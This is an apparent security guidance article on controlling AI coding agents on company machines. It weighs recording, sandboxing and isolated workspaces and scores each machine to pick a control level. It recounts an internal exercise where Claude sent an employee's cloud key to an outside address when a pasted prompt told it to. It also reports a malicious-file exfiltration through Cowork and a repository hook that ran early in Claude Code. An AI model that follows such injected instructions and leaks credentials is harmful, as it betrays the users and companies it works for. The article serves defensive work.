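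A model that resists attacks can still follow harmful instructions from its own user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into pasting a prompt that looked like ordinary setup instructions. One step was to read the employee's cloud key and send it to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the request came from the user, there was little to mark it as an attack for the model's defences to catch.

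Recording would have helped the company find and replace the key, but only after it was stolen. This approach is reasonable on machines where anything an agent could steal is easy to replace.

### The case for enforcing limits

A rule against reading the key file, or one against connecting to unknown addresses, would have stopped that theft no matter who wrote the prompt. Limits can also save developers time, as the 84% reduction in permission prompts suggests. Of Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 82% said they were more willing to grant permissions in a controlled or isolated environment.

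The main objection to stronger controls is the upkeep. Anthropic calls sandboxing high-maintenance because someone has to configure each new capability. A team that can't answer requests quickly will push developers towards the workarounds described above.

Limits can also have gaps. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, needed access to Anthropic's API. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could give Claude an attacker's API key and make it upload the user's files to the attacker's account through that permitted address. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that accepts only the session's own token.

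Claude Code had a different gap. It read a project's settings before the user agreed to trust the folder, so a hook an attacker placed in a repository could run immediately. Anthropic has fixed this too. Both cases are reasons to keep recording what agents do after setting limits, because a rule that looks correct can still let an attack through.

### The case for an isolated workspace

A company can also run the whole agent in a container, a virtual machine or a remote workspace. This also restricts the parts of the agent that a shell sandbox leaves out, and the developer's keys can stay outside. In Claude Code's web version, for example, a proxy outside the workspace holds the git credentials and adds them to a request only after checking that the agent is pushing to the permitted branch.

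Fishbein's second reason for recommending isolation is that it makes the agent's activity easier to distinguish from the developer's. This solves the shared-account problem without the need to compare process trees.

However, a virtual machine can also hide the agent from EDR, as companies that evaluated Claude Cowork found. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs afterwards but says that this isn't live monitoring. A company that builds its own workspaces can install a sensor inside each one, and should test the sensor before moving agents there.

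Isolation also breaks some work. In Cowork's first design, the agent couldn't run if the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent's main loop outside it and left only code execution inside. It also moved local MCP servers out, partly because some had to connect to databases on the user's machine. Developers who depend on local databases or attached devices will have the same problem.

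An isolated agent can still damage the project it is working on or send data to a permitted address. Isolation protects best when the workspace contains no long-lived secrets. If a developer copies in their usual keys to make the tools work, the company still has the overhead of isolation but loses much of its benefit.

### Scoring a machine

The right level depends on what an agent could steal or damage, who could misdirect it, and how far it could get before someone noticed. The table scores each of these from 0 to 2.

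| Score | Secrets the agent could reach | Untrusted content it reads | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Short-lived keys for test services | The company's own code and documents | Short tasks while the developer watches |
| 1 | Long-lived development keys or sensitive source code | Public packages and web pages | Longer tasks, with a sandbox or classifier checking actions |
| 2 | Keys that can change production systems or publish software | Text that strangers can submit, such as public issues | Unattended work, or a permission-bypass flag |

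Approval prompts don't lower the autonomy score, because people approve most dangerous commands. The total determines the level:

| Total | Level | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Record | Collect events and alert on them; block only the few actions already marked for blocking in the alert table, such as decrypting browser passwords |
| 3–4 | Limit | Add a sandbox with restricted reads, writes and domains; turn off permission bypass |
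| 5–6 | Isolate | Run the agent in a separate workspace without long-lived secrets, with its own sensor and a network filter outside it |

The total is misleading in two cases. A machine that scores 2 for secrets needs at least the "limit" level, whatever its total, because an agent can misuse a production key even without an attacker. A machine that scores 2 for both secrets and untrusted content needs isolation, even if the developer watches the agent, because one successful injection could reach every user of the software.

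The cut-offs are judgment calls, since nobody knows how often agents cause harm in ordinary coding. A team can check them against its own incidents and move a cut-off if most of those incidents happen on machines at one level.

### Three machines

| Machine | Secrets | Untrusted content | Autonomy | Total | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front-end developer's laptop | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Record |
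| Production engineer's laptop | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | Limit |
| Release runner with an agent | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | Isolate |

**The front-end developer** builds web pages against test services. Her agent installs public packages and reads documentation, and she checks its work every few minutes. Recording the agent's activity is enough, and she can keep using her debugger and local server without asking for permission.

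If she also stored a key for publishing the company's packages, her secrets score would rise to 2 and the laptop would move to "limit". Moving that key to the release system would take less work than maintaining a sandbox for her. If she used a permission-bypass flag, the total would be 3. A sandbox would then be worth maintaining, because it would remove most of the prompts she was trying to avoid.

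**The production engineer** keeps a cloud key that can change live systems. The sandbox should block the agent from reading the key, and the engineer can approve a short-lived token whenever a task needs production access. These requests should be rare enough for the engineer to read each one carefully, unlike a stream of prompts about shell commands.

The engineer also needs a way to work during an outage, when a blocked command could prolong the failure. The team can agree in advance on an exception that expires after an hour, with everything the agent does recorded. If the engineer wants the agent to work alone overnight, the total rises to 5, and the job should run in an isolated workspace without the production key.

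**The release runner** publishes the company's software. If it also runs an agent that writes release notes from public issues and pull requests, strangers can write text that the agent will read on the same machine as the publishing key. Something similar happened at Cline.

The simplest fix is to have the agent write the notes in a separate job that has no publishing key and can't write to the release job's cache. That job scores 0 for secrets, 2 for untrusted content and 2 for autonomy, so it needs only the "limit" level. The release job no longer contains an agent, but it still needs the monitoring and outside network filter described for runners.

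A machine's score can change without a decision by the company. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans in August 2026 and intends to do the same for enterprise customers. A developer who used to watch short tasks may start leaving the agent alone for an hour, which raises the autonomy score from 0 to 1. Administrators can keep the starting mode fixed with the `defaultMode` setting and rescore the machines before changing it.
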